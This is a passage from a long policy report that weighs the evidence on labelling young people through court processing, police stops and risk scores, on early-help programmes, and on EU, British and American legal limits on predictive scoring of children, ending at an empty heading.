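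Cauffman and her co-authors studied first-time offenders directly, and their results were less favourable to the courts. They followed 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 for five years after a first arrest in California, Louisiana or Pennsylvania. Officials had taken 547 of them to court and diverted the other 669. The researchers could not assign boys at random, so they included only offences, such as theft and simple assault, for which roughly half of first-time cases (35% to 65%) had gone to court in the past.

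They then weighted the boys using 33 characteristics, including earlier offending, IQ, schooling, family background and attitudes to the police. This method gives more weight to a boy who went to court even though his background made diversion likely, because he resembles the boys who were diverted. After weighting, the two groups no longer differed significantly on any of the 33 characteristics.

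Over the five years, police rearrested about 60% of the boys who had gone to court and 43% of those diverted. About 28% of the court group and 17% of the diverted group spent time locked up. The difference was much smaller in the boys' own accounts. Those who had gone to court had about 21% higher odds of reporting violence in a given year, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the range of offences they reported. The court group also had more delinquent friends, and 71% of them finished high school within five years, compared with 78% of the diverted boys, as the idea of lost ties would predict.

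Closer monitoring of the formally processed boys could account for the whole gap in arrests between them and the diverted boys. If every boy committed ten offences over the five years, a 5.5% chance of arrest per offence would lead to at least one arrest for 43% of boys, and an 8.8% chance would lead to at least one for 60%. Some difference in detection is plausible because courts and probation officers typically supervised the formally processed boys for six to 12 months, while diverted boys had one to six months of probation. Police also rearrested 53% of Black boys, 53% of Hispanic boys and 36% of white boys, although the three groups reported similar amounts of offending.

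Weighting can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. A prosecutor may have known how strong the evidence was, or noticed that a boy's parents had given up on him. Cauffman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause, yet they conclude that formal processing does more harm than good. They also cite a 20-year study of low-income young people in Montreal in which juvenile justice intervention raised the likelihood of adult crime sevenfold, after allowing for self-reported delinquency. Effects in the randomised trials are much smaller, so differences between the young people probably explain much of that increase.

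### Charges and hearings in Edinburgh

The Edinburgh Study of Youth Transitions and Crime has followed about 4,300 people who started secondary school in the city in 1998. In Scotland, police can refer a child to an official called the reporter, who decides whether to bring the child to a children's hearing, a lay panel that can order compulsory supervision. McAra and McVie examined whether contact with this system helped young people stop offending in *Youth Justice?* (2007), and summarised the results in *Youth Crime and Justice* (2010).

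The researchers matched young people who had reached each stage of the system with others who had similar backgrounds and similar self-reported offending but had not reached that stage. The table shows the share who reported serious offending a year later.

| Furthest stage reached | Reached this stage | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Police charge | 49% | 50% |
| Referral to the reporter | 50% | 47% |
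| Children's hearing | 72% | 53% |

Only the difference after a hearing was statistically significant. Closer watching can't explain it, because the figures are self-reported. But a hearing brought compulsory supervision as well as a label, and reporters tended to choose children whose files listed many problems. If the matching missed some of those problems, these children would probably have done worse even without a hearing.

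The results for charges and referrals count against the stronger claim that any contact with the police pushes a child into crime, but they don't rule out a modest effect. The charged group had only 99 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

The Edinburgh data also provide direct evidence that having a record makes further records more likely. At 15, young people whom police had charged in earlier years had 7.4 times the odds of another charge, after allowing for serious offending, truancy, drug use and the amount of police contact that year. Those odds would raise a 5% chance of being charged to about 28%. An earlier charge can be a legitimate reason to charge someone again rather than give a warning, and it may partly reflect offending that the questionnaires missed. Even so, teenagers who report the same behaviour can have very different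 chances of getting a new record.

McAra and McVie made a further comparison, which is less convincing than it looks, between 34 people whose convictions started early and kept mounting and 24 whose convictions started equally early but stopped. Both groups reported similar amounts of serious offending from ages 12 to 17. But between ages 12 and 15, the share warned or charged by police rose from 48% to 96% in the first group and fell from 59% to 53% in the second. School exclusion also doubled in the first group during the early years of secondary school.

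But the researchers had sorted people by their convictions, so the group with more convictions was bound to have more charges. The groups were also too small to be sure that their offending was similar. The Nuffield Foundation's *Causes and Impact of Offending and Criminal Justice Pathways* (2022) later analysed the same cohort, using convictions up to age 34 and comparing more people. The 64 with the most persistent convictions reported markedly more serious offending at 15 and 16 than the 294 whose convictions tailed off in their twenties. This suggests that at least some of the difference between the two groups' conviction records reflects behaviour.

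### Police stops

A police stop is much milder than a court case, but it is closer to what a target list usually leads to. Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues (2019), in *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops*, surveyed 645 mostly Black and Latino boys at six high schools in heavily policed parts of a southern American city. Starting at about age 15, the boys reported every six months for two school years how often police had stopped them on foot and how often they had done any of 15 delinquent acts, such as stealing something worth more than $50.

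Boys who reported more police stops in one survey reported more delinquency six, 12 and 18 months later. The model adjusted for each boy's previous delinquency, age, family type, school, grades and attitudes to the police, in effect comparing boys who had started from the same level of delinquency. Delinquency did not significantly predict later stops.

The effect was small. Del Toro and his co-authors estimated it at 0.10 standard deviations of delinquency for each stop, and 0.50 for the 78 boys whom police had stopped five or more times. It was stronger for younger boys and did not vary by race. Stopped boys also reported more stress, anxiety and depression six months later, and boys in distress reported more delinquency six months after that. This fits general strain theory, which holds that people under stress are more likely to break the law, but distress explained only part of the link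 between stops and delinquency.

These results don't rely on arrest records, so they are evidence that behaviour changed. They are weaker evidence that stops caused the change. A boy who fell in with new friends between two surveys might be stopped more often and also commit more offences, and his answers from six months earlier would not reveal the new friendships. Boys who are more open about being stopped may also be more open about their offences. The finding that delinquency didn't lead to stops is less certain than it sounds, because the link between delinquency and later stops only narrowly missed statistical significance in the simplest version of the model.

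Many boys also dropped out or left most questions blank. The study began with 1,401 participants, and only 158 of the final 645 answered all four surveys. Those who left after the first survey had reported more stops and delinquency than those who stayed. Del Toro and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative. They may be right, but the later behavior of the boys who left is unknown.

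### The harm of leaving offending alone

Some officials believe that minor offences lead to serious ones, and that a court can frighten young people into stopping or get them into treatment. Petrosino and her co-authors mention two Pennsylvania studies in which young people who went through the juvenile court earlier were less likely to have an adult conviction. Those studies tracked cases instead of assigning them at random, so the young people who went to court earlier may have differed in other ways from those who went later. Much of the evidence that labelling increases offending has the same weakness.

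The stronger argument concerns victims. In the Edinburgh cohort, 713 people reported serious offending in every survey during their teens, and 48% of them were still unknown to any justice agency at 34, according to the Nuffield Foundation. "Serious" is broad here and includes carrying a weapon and riding in a stolen car. But it also includes robbery and assault, and many of the victims were probably other teenagers. *Policing, Children and Violence* (2026), guidance for police leaders from the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that funds research on preventing youth violence, reports a survey of more than 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. Nearly one in five had been a victim of violence, and nearly three in ten of those victims needed medical treatment.

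The Youth Endowment Fund's guidance recommends better stop and search, rather than advising police to keep away from children, on the grounds that good practice is more likely to reduce violence while poor practice damages trust. It also recommends that forces develop a fair and effective approach to resolving cases outside court. It says this can reduce violence, but that forces often do it badly and unfairly. The Fund calls its recommendations "best bets" based on average effects, so they can't show how repeated stops affect a particular boy.

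Police contact may reduce crime in an area and still harm some of the people stopped there. Del Toro and his co-authors cite a 2017 review by the American National Academies of Sciences, which found that proactive policing (going out to prevent crime instead of waiting for calls) seems to lower crime. According to the same review, researchers had mostly ignored its long-term effects and its effects on young people. By contrast, the experiments that assigned individuals to court or diversion followed those individuals, so they couldn't show whether prosecuting fewer teenagers would embolden others.

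Diversion is also different from doing nothing. The diverted boys in the Crossroads study had to do things like write apology letters, attend anger management classes or complete community service. Their results support a lighter response to a first offence of moderate seriousness, but provide little evidence about the effects of ignoring a boy who keeps robbing people.

Persistent offenders are the hardest case because officials can't easily identify them early enough to act. Between the ages of 18 and 20, the 64 people in Edinburgh with the most persistent convictions had almost the same chance of conviction as the 294 whose convictions later tailed off. If officials had pursued everyone with that kind of record, over four-fifths of their effort would have gone to people who were going to slow down or stop anyway. Leaving them all alone would not have helped the victims of either group.

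### From police contact to a score

All these studies measure the effect of a stop, a charge, a hearing or a court case. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of being scored or listed. The evaluations of the Australian target list, London's gang list and Amsterdam's Top600 came closest, but each measured the combined effect of listing, police attention and sometimes help. The Australian and London evaluations found less offending after listing, while the Amsterdam evaluation found no sign of a benefit.

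In the Edinburgh study, social work or hearing files recorded behavioural problems in 105 children by the age of five. By 22, 46% of these children had a criminal conviction, compared with about 15% of the cohort. McAra and McVie see this as a first indication of a labelling effect. But they had no comparison group of children with similar problems whom agencies had overlooked, so social workers may simply have noticed the children with the worst difficulties.

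A score's effects depend on who knows about it. It can't directly change a child's self-image if nobody tells the child, as in Pasco County. It can change how teachers treat a pupil only if the teachers find out, which was possible in Bristol's schools. Police, however, can start watching someone more closely without anyone else seeing the list. Extra police attention is therefore the most likely source of harm from a secret police list, although children may learn that they are on it, as some in New South Wales did.

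The American survey suggests that one extra stop resulting from a listing would change a young person's behaviour very little, if at all. It can't give an estimate for the most heavily policed children, because its highest answer option was "four or more" stops in six months. Some of the young people on the New South Wales list had far more police contact than that.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a flag by comparing children just above a score's threshold with children just below it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the flag, so any later difference in self-reported offending would probably come from the flag and whatever followed from it. Researchers would then need logs of every stop, visit and offer of help to work out which of these mattered. The New South Wales software had a suitable threshold, but officers often listed young people who scored below it,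 which would have weakened the comparison.

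## Whether selecting young people for early help prevents crime

The case for scoring children rests mainly on using the scores to send a mentor or therapist instead of a police officer. Such help is scarce. Suppose a town has places for 1,120 of its 10,000 children, 200 of whom will offend seriously without help, and the help prevents one in five of the future offenders it reaches from offending. If the town fills the places at random, it will reach about 22 future offenders and stop four or five of them. If it uses the tool in the worked example near the start, it will reach 140 and stop 28, about six times as many for the same money.

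Defenders add that not intervening is also a choice. The Ministry of Justice points to the murder of three children in Southport by a 17-year-old whom several agencies already knew, and warns that "benign neglect, however well-intentioned, is still neglect". It also cites a 2016 estimate that late intervention costs England and Wales almost £17 billion a year.

Selecting young people for early help prevents crime only if the agency finds the right children and what it then does helps them. Each condition needs its own evidence. Finding the right children is harder than it looks, because a risk score predicts who will offend, while the agency needs to know whose offending it can prevent.

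### Well-meant programmes that did harm

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, is the classic warning that early help can fail to prevent crime. Its staff put 506 boys into matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. For about five years, counsellors visited the chosen boys' homes, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent some of them to summer camp. Joan McCord traced the men decades later for *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). Two-thirds of the treated men who replied said that the programme had helped them. But about as many treated as untreated men had committed crimes, and treated offenders were more likely to have committed more than one.

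McCord later counted bad outcomes such as serious convictions, early death and alcoholism. In 64 pairs only the treated man had a bad outcome, and in 39 pairs only the untreated man did. But Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention*, found no significant difference in death rates. It is safer to conclude that years of kindly attention did not reduce crime and may have made some boys' lives worse.

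The evidence against prison visits is more consistent. In programmes such as Scared Straight, which started in New Jersey in the 1970s, prisoners try to frighten teenagers with accounts of prison life. Petrosino and his colleagues, who also reviewed the trials of court processing, combined seven randomized trials and found that the visits raised the odds of a new offence by about 70%. If 40% of teenagers would have reoffended without a visit, about 53% would do so after one. The Youth Endowment Fund now tells police leaders in England and Wales to stop running prison awareness programmes and boot camps because they are likely to increase violence. It also advises them to give less priority to knife education and police in schools, whose effects on violence are unknown.

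*When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) proposed that help can backfire when it brings high-risk teenagers together, because they may reward one another's stories of rule-breaking with laughter and attention. In one of the trials it described, researchers randomly assigned 119 high-risk young adolescents to different combinations of parent groups and teenage groups, or to a comparison condition. Those in the teenage groups smoked more afterwards, and their teachers reported more delinquency, with effects still visible three years later. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, too, the harm was concentrated among boys who had been to summer camp more than once.

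Weiss and colleagues (2005) reviewed many more trials in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youths* and found little sign that group treatment usually does harm. Harm is still a particular risk for a scheme that works from a list, since the cheapest way to help thirty flagged pupils is to treat them as a group. Pupils whom the score has wrongly flagged would have the most to lose.

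### Programmes that reduced offending

Other trials give the defenders real support. The table shows several in which chance decided who was offered the programme.

| Programme | Young people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Big Brothers Big Sisters (mentoring) | 959 American children aged 10 to 16 | Hit other people about a third less often over 18 months, by their own account |
| Becoming a Man (group therapy in Chicago schools) | 2,740 boys in the first trial | Across two trials, 45–50% fewer arrests for violence during the programme |
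| One Summer Plus (a summer job with a mentor, Chicago) | 1,634 pupils at high-violence schools | 43% fewer arrests for violence over 16 months |
| Multisystemic therapy (intensive work with the family, Missouri) | 176 young offenders | 26% rearrested within four years, against 71% after individual therapy |

Becoming a Man teaches boys in groups to slow down and think before they react, which is another reason not to treat grouping as always harmful. But a programme that works in one place may not work in another. The Missouri trial of multisystemic therapy involved one of the therapy's developers. When Fonagy and colleagues tested the therapy on 684 English families in the START trial (2018), it did no better than the usual services at keeping children out of care or preventing offences. The usual services in England may have been better than those in Missouri, but an English council can't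 count on the American result.

Parents, schools, courts or the young people themselves provided the candidates for these four programmes, so none needed a database of children's histories. The closest thing to a fair trial of early screening followed by help is Fast Track, an American experiment that began in the early 1990s. Teachers and parents rated the behaviour of 9,594 children in kindergarten, and researchers selected 891 with the worst ratings. They randomly chose which schools' children would get help. The help lasted ten years and included parent groups, home visits, tutoring and training in social skills.

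Dodge and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Early Intervention on Psychopathology, Crime, and Well-Being at Age 25*, found that 59% of the helped group had at least one psychiatric or substance abuse problem at 25, compared with 69% of the comparison group. The helped group also had fewer and less serious convictions for violent and drug crime. So it is possible to select five-year-olds by their behaviour and do them some good. But the programme lasted a decade, cost about $58,000 a child, and relied on adults who knew the children to select them, so it has little in common with a police visit or a short course.

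The British government's Supporting Families programme gave whole families a single coordinated plan. The Ministry of Justice says that an evaluation found significant reductions in convictions and custodial sentences among children, and a return of £2.28 for every £1 spent. An earlier evaluation of the programme's first phase, then called Troubled Families, found no clear effect.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

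Chicago police put much more work into predicting who would be shot than into deciding what to do about it. For the 2013 pilot, the Illinois Institute of Technology built a model with only two inputs, both from arrest records. The first was how many people arrested with the person later became homicide victims. The second was how many other homicide victims were linked to the person indirectly, through someone who had been arrested with both of them. The model gave recent links more weight. A young man could therefore score highly because of the people he had been arrested with, even if he had never been violent.

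Police used these scores and their own intelligence to list 426 people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports that 96% were male and 77% were Black. On average, they were just under 23 at their last arrest and had been arrested about 19 times. So the first list was mostly young adults whom police already knew well, with some teenagers.

District commanders received the names but almost no guidance. Most commanders told officers to visit the people on the list or approach them if they noticed them. Only one of the 22 districts sent someone from a non-profit group with the police to offer services. Saunders and her colleagues sat in on 48 presentations that commanders gave to their superiors, and in more than two-thirds nobody mentioned the list. The researchers questioned whether the scheme counted as prevention.

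To measure the list's effect, the researchers looked for similar people whom police had left off it. Such people existed because some districts had too few high scorers to fill their quota, while headquarters removed some high scorers from the list in other districts. The researchers weighted the unlisted group to resemble the listed one in age, arrests, earlier police contact and links to victims, then adjusted for the remaining differences.

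Over the next year, listed people were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Their odds of being arrested for a shooting were 2.9 times as high, although this rests on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group. They also had more recorded contact with police, but that did not account for the extra arrests. Police explained the arrests by saying that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped solve some shootings, or it may have drawn suspicion towards the people on it. Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely that listing had caused more shootings, but could not rule it out.

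Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared, but the decline had begun before the list existed. When the researchers repeated the calculation with false starting dates from the previous six months, they found falls of a similar size or larger.

Better help could not have changed the citywide figures much. Three of the 426 people on the list were killed within the year, a rate of 0.7%, compared with about 0.4% among unlisted people with links to victims. Chicago had 405 homicides in that time, so saving everyone on the list would have reduced the total only to 402.

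The developers replaced the model several times. They reported that 29% of the 400 highest scorers in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a far better figure, but it covers shootings as well as killings, and offenders as well as victims. Police also said in 2016 that three out of four shooting victims were on the list, though Chicago magazine noted that outsiders could not verify this. The claim is weaker evidence for the scores if the list is long. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. In the pilot year, 79% of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a list that long would include many of the victims even if the scores were useless.

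That count comes from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), which examined the last two versions. By then the inputs included age at latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, and having been shot or assaulted. One version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation. Younger people got higher scores, but police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone scored at 17 would still have had a 17-year-old's score at 19.

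The selection also failed as a way to find people who needed help. A gunshot victim with no arrest record got no score, while an arrest for a minor driving offence could be enough to get one. Arrests counted even if a court later acquitted the person. Every officer could see the results, but few understood them. One commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed 16% as members.

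Some people with high scores received visits that connected them to social services. But police rules allowed harsher charges if they were arrested again after a visit, so the visits combined help with a threat. Officers could also use scores when choosing people for tougher prosecution. The police closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. It had received $3.8 million in grants. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither the police nor the RAND researchers had evaluated versions two to five.

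### Los Angeles County's pilot

From late 2012, Los Angeles County's child welfare department tried something closer to what defenders have in mind, using a ten-factor screen to pick out children aged 10 to 17 who were likely to get into trouble with the law. The factors included earlier abuse investigations, drug use and time in a group home. Software alerted the child's social worker, not the police, and the social worker was supposed to arrange extra help.

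In Pacific Standard's *Should Los Angeles County Predict Which Children Will Become Criminals?*, Shay Bilchik, a juvenile justice reformer who advised on the project, gave a modest example of what an alert might achieve. A foster carer's contract may require the carer to collect a child at three o'clock, which rules out choir or sport. An overloaded social worker might never notice this, but an alert would prompt them to look at the file and change the contract.

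Among flagged children who got the usual services, 9% were arrested within six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This L.A. County program may have kept some at-risk youths...* (2016). The rate was 7% in a group where some children got extra help, and zero in the group where staff carried out the plan most fully. Each group had only 70 to 83 children, so about seven, six and none were arrested. A gap between seven and none would not often arise by chance, but the true arrest rate in the last group could still have been as high as 5%.

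Timing is a bigger problem than size. The county grouped children by when it flagged them, in successive periods between 2012 and 2014, rather than at random. The department reorganised its staff during that time, and this or any other change could have affected arrests. The evaluator, the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, acknowledged that it could not attribute the results to the extra services, because it had too little information to tell whether the last group's services were different or better. It had also designed the screen and sold the county the software that sent the alerts, though it denied any conflict of interest. The pilot, which ended in 2014, is a good reason to run a proper trial but not a substitute for one.

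Without extra help, only 9% of the children flagged as high risk were arrested in the next six months. An agency that looked only at the flagged children it helped could therefore have reported a 91% success rate even if its help had no effect.

### Turnaround and the 7% figure

The British government reports almost exactly this kind of figure for Turnaround, its main early help programme in England and Wales. Turnaround began in December 2022 and serves children aged 10 to 17 on the edge of the justice system, such as those under investigation or involved in repeated antisocial behaviour. It does not use a risk score. Local youth offending teams receive about £3,000 a child and choose the help, most often mentoring or emotional support. Children take part voluntarily and don't have to admit an offence.

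By the end of 2024, 7% of the children who had completed the Turnaround programme had since received a caution or sentence. The Ministry of Justice quoted this figure in May 2026 when it announced £15.4 million a year for the programme, enough for 12,000 more children over three years. In its policy paper, the ministry calls the programme "effective".

The 7% figure alone can't show whether Turnaround worked, because that depends on how many of the same children would have received a caution or sentence without it. If 14% would have, the programme halved the rate. If 7% would have, it achieved nothing, and if 5% would have, it did harm. Scared Straight shows how badly such figures can mislead. The 1978 documentary that made it famous reported that 16 of the 17 teenagers it filmed had stayed out of trouble for three months, a success rate of 94%.

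The official evaluation, by Turner, Schei and colleagues (2026), in *Turnaround Programme*, reveals several reasons why 7% might be low whatever the programme did.

- It covers only children who finished. About 77% of those who started did so, and children who drop out of a programme are often the ones in most trouble.
- The follow-up was meant to last 12 months but was still under way for many children. Someone who finished in September 2024 had been followed for only three months.
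- It leaves out offences that police dealt with informally. Some teams reported that Turnaround had made officers more confident about choosing milder outcomes, which would lower the figure even if children behaved no differently.

Counting only the children who finish could by itself make Turnaround appear to work. Suppose the programme has no effect, and 77 of every 100 children finish it. If 7% of those who finish and 20% of the 23 who drop out are later cautioned or sentenced, the rate for all 100 is 10%. Comparing only the finishers with similar children elsewhere, 10% of whom were cautioned or sentenced, would wrongly suggest that Turnaround had cut offending by 30%.

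Turner and colleagues had no comparison group and describe their conclusions about impact as "suggestive rather than definitive". They also interviewed 26 children and 25 parents and surveyed staff, and most spoke well of the programme. These accounts are good evidence that families liked it and felt listened to, but weaker evidence about its effect on crime. Men in the Cambridge-Somerville study were also grateful for their programme, although it had not reduced their offending.

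Before the 2026 evaluation began, *Pre-evaluation assessment* (Edbrooke-Childs, Cattan and colleagues, 2024) considered different ways to measure Turnaround's impact. The Youth Endowment Fund paid for this feasibility study, and its *Turnaround Programme* page says the £200,000 grant covered only this scoping work. The 2026 evaluation instead studied how teams ran the programme and left its effect on offending to future research.

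There are decent reasons to think Turnaround might work. Turner and colleagues cite research in which diverting children before court reduced reoffending by 13%. But that research compares diversion with prosecution, and many of the children in Turnaround faced no prosecution. Teams received 38,704 referrals in two years, more than they could fund, so they could have allocated some places by lottery and, a year later, compared the children who got a place with those who didn't.

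### When the harm outweighs the benefit

A programme can help the children it was designed for and still do no good overall. The tool in the worked example correctly flagged 140 children and wrongly flagged 980. If the programme prevents serious offending in 20% of the 140, it avoids 28 cases. If being singled out, or mixing with more delinquent children, raises the risk among the 980 by three percentage points, it adds about 29. The town would have spent £3.4 million, at Turnaround's price, and had about one more case of serious offending than without the programme.

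Both percentages are assumptions, and no study has measured how much harm an offer of help does to a child whom a score has wrongly flagged. For voluntary tutoring the harm may well be zero, in which case the town avoids all 28 cases at about £120,000 each. The useful figure is the break-even point, or how large the rise among wrongly flagged children must be to cancel the benefit:

break-even rise = share of cases prevented × correctly flagged ÷ wrongly flagged

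In this example, it is 0.20 × 140 ÷ 980, or 2.9 percentage points. The table applies the formula to other groups, using the same imaginary tool and 20% success rate.

| Who is scored | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Cases prevented | Break-even rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 children, 2% offend seriously | 140 | 980 | 28 | 2.9 |
| The same children, stricter threshold | 80 | 196 | 16 | 8.2 |
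| 10,000 children, 8 commit a knife offence | 6 | 999 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 young offenders, 40% reoffend | 280 | 60 | 56 | 93 |

Among young people who have already offended, harm to those wrongly flagged could hardly outweigh the benefit of a programme that works. The danger for this group is a programme like Scared Straight, which makes even the correctly flagged more likely to offend. When a whole school population is screened for a rare crime, harm far too small for an ordinary trial to detect is enough to outweigh the benefit. An agency that wants to screen this widely would therefore need to offer help that is very unlikely to hurt anyone, which favours tutoring, family support or a summer job over anything that involves the police.

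## Legal limits and moral arguments over scoring children

Even if a scheme prevents more offences than it causes, it can still break the law or treat the children it flags in a way that nobody could justify to them. The European Union has gone furthest in limiting such schemes by law, while Britain and the United States rely mostly on general rules about discrimination and personal records.

### The European ban and the word "solely"

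The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for instance to predict their behaviour. The traits can include nationality, address, debts, number of children and type of car. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers both the sellers of such systems and the authorities that use them.

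The Act makes an exception for software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to that crime. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives a permitted example in which police use AI to help investigate two people they suspect of planning an armed robbery because the two discussed buying guns in chat groups. An official who merely approves a score afterwards would not satisfy the exception, because the facts must be established before the software is used.

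A tool can also fall outside the ban if it uses other information, because its predictions then no longer rest "solely" on profiling. The Commission says this information must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that agencies cannot evade the ban by adding a token fact. But Germany's Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the courts will make the final decision.

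In one of the Commission's examples, a police department rates how likely children are to commit violent and property offences, partly from the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends. Officers then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth care services. The Commission thinks the ban is likely to cover this system.

The example resembles ProKid+, the algorithm that chose 125 young people for Amsterdam's Top400 in 2016, but the city would have two defences if it did the same today. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, which excludes simple rules that people write for a computer to carry out. ProKid+ had fixed rules, and most of the other Top400 selections came from counting arrests and signs of concern. The city could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply, even though a fixed rule and a trained model can have the same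 effect on a boy's life.

The city could also argue in its defence that police had arrested all 125 as suspects in the previous five years. An arrest is verifiable, but an old arrest for shoplifting is a poor predictor of whether a boy will commit a robbery. If ProKid+ counted as AI, this defence would be weak for those who had no serious offence on record. It would be stronger under the stricter 2025 arrest criteria.

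The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, and this ban may matter more for schemes that combine school, family and police records. It applies when a score based on people's behaviour or characteristics leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The score doesn't have to be the only reason for the treatment, and the person doesn't have to suffer a particular harm. Being singled out for extra inspections can be enough. The guidelines' examples of banned practices include a public agency profiling families to find children at risk and removing children over minor matters, such as a parent's missed doctor's appointments.

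A European version of Pasco County's school list, which used grades and abuse histories to pick out possible future criminals, could fall under this ban. Police would reply that the Commission allows them to combine data from several settings if the data are relevant to preventing crime and the treatment is proportionate. That would be hard to show for a child listed because of a D grade, and easier for one with several recent arrests for violence.

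### Duties for tools that remain legal

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act's crime-prediction ban does not outlaw crime prediction in general. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, unless software uses a neighbourhood's risk to profile someone who lives there. Predictions of minor administrative offences are also exempt.

Most police tools that predict individual offending and are not banned count as "high-risk". Their users must assign oversight to trained staff who understand the tool's limits, can avoid trusting it too readily and have the authority to stop using it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the bans in force and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its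 design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without meeting these duties.

The same regulation makes fairness testing easier. Agencies that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. Previously, only the providers of those systems could do this.

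The Dutch probation service's OxRec tool, which predicts reoffending, shows why such duties matter. The Commission's guidelines cite it in a passage on the opportunities of prediction. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found its risk estimates were wrong in a quarter of cases, and that it relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

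### Children's rights, British law and American school records

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Britain and the Netherlands have ratified and the United States has not. Its general comments carry authority but don't bind courts. General Comment 24 (2019), on child justice, supports early help, especially for struggling families and children who have stopped attending school. It also says that authorities should divert a child from prosecution only if there is compelling evidence of an offence and the child freely accepts responsibility. The Top400 had a lower threshold for at least two years of official attention, since an arrest could count even without a conviction.

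General Comment 25 (2021), on the digital environment, asks governments to make sure that police profiling and surveillance do not unfairly target children suspected of crimes or violate their privacy, dignity and freedom of association. It also opposes routine surveillance and surveillance without the child's knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with Amsterdam's covert use of street coaches. However, the comment doesn't rule out scoring altogether.

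In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. A British council that copied the Top400 would have to make similar checks, but the duty does not guarantee an equal result. A family could also claim indirect discrimination if the scheme's criteria put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. The council would then have to show that the criteria were a proportionate way to prevent crime, which would be difficult without evidence that the scheme worked.

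British data protection law protects people against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Parliament loosened these rules in 2025, but they would do little for children on a list like the Top400 anyway, because officials checked each case by hand. These children would get more protection from public bodies' broader duties to keep data accurate, use no more than they need and assess high-risk projects in advance. Police must also distinguish victims from suspects as far as possible, which would be a problem for a list that counted domestic violence against a boy the same way as domestic violence he had committed.

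In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally stops schools that receive federal money from sharing pupils' records without a parent's consent. It makes exceptions for emergencies, staff with a legitimate educational interest, and some disclosures to the juvenile justice system under state law. A school can treat a deputy as staff for this purpose if it controls how the deputy uses the records, but predicting which pupils will become criminals is hard to describe as an educational interest. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue to enforce the Act, so they have to complain to the federal government. The Act also doesn't regulate the score itself or apply to a list built from police records alone.

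### Judging a child by what others did

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects to risk profiling because it targets people based on group probabilities instead of their own behaviour. A boy gets a high score because other boys with similar records went on to offend. He isn't responsible for what they did, and most boys with his score may never offend.

The philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the best-known reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that almost all judgements about individuals depend on generalisations. A youth worker who worries about a boy because he has started carrying a knife is also relying on what has happened with other boys. Talking to the boy can bring out facts that a database lacks, but the youth worker still needs generalisations to interpret them.

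Schauer's argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that every generalisation is equally fair. Carrying a knife is something the boy did, while having a brother with a criminal record is not. Many people seem to care about this difference. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on the kinds of information COMPAS uses. Most thought it fair to use the current charge and the defendant's own criminal history, but far fewer approved of using the criminal records of family and friends, or the defendant's education. Their answers depended partly on whether the information was relevant and reliable, and whether the defendant had any control over it.

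The survey was about adults who already faced charges, and people might object less to using family information to offer a child a tutor. Early screening could still meet similar objections. A child who has never offended has no charges or convictions to score, so a model has to rely on the school and family information that respondents liked least.

The better risk instruments predict reoffending moderately well on cases their developers never saw, so "pseudoscience", a term for risk profiling used by researchers Amnesty cites, is too strong for them. Amnesty argues more convincingly that better data would not remove the problem, because an agency also chooses which behaviour to look for. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of who will be caught with cannabis would send officers to the places where they already search people.

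### The bias of unaided judgement

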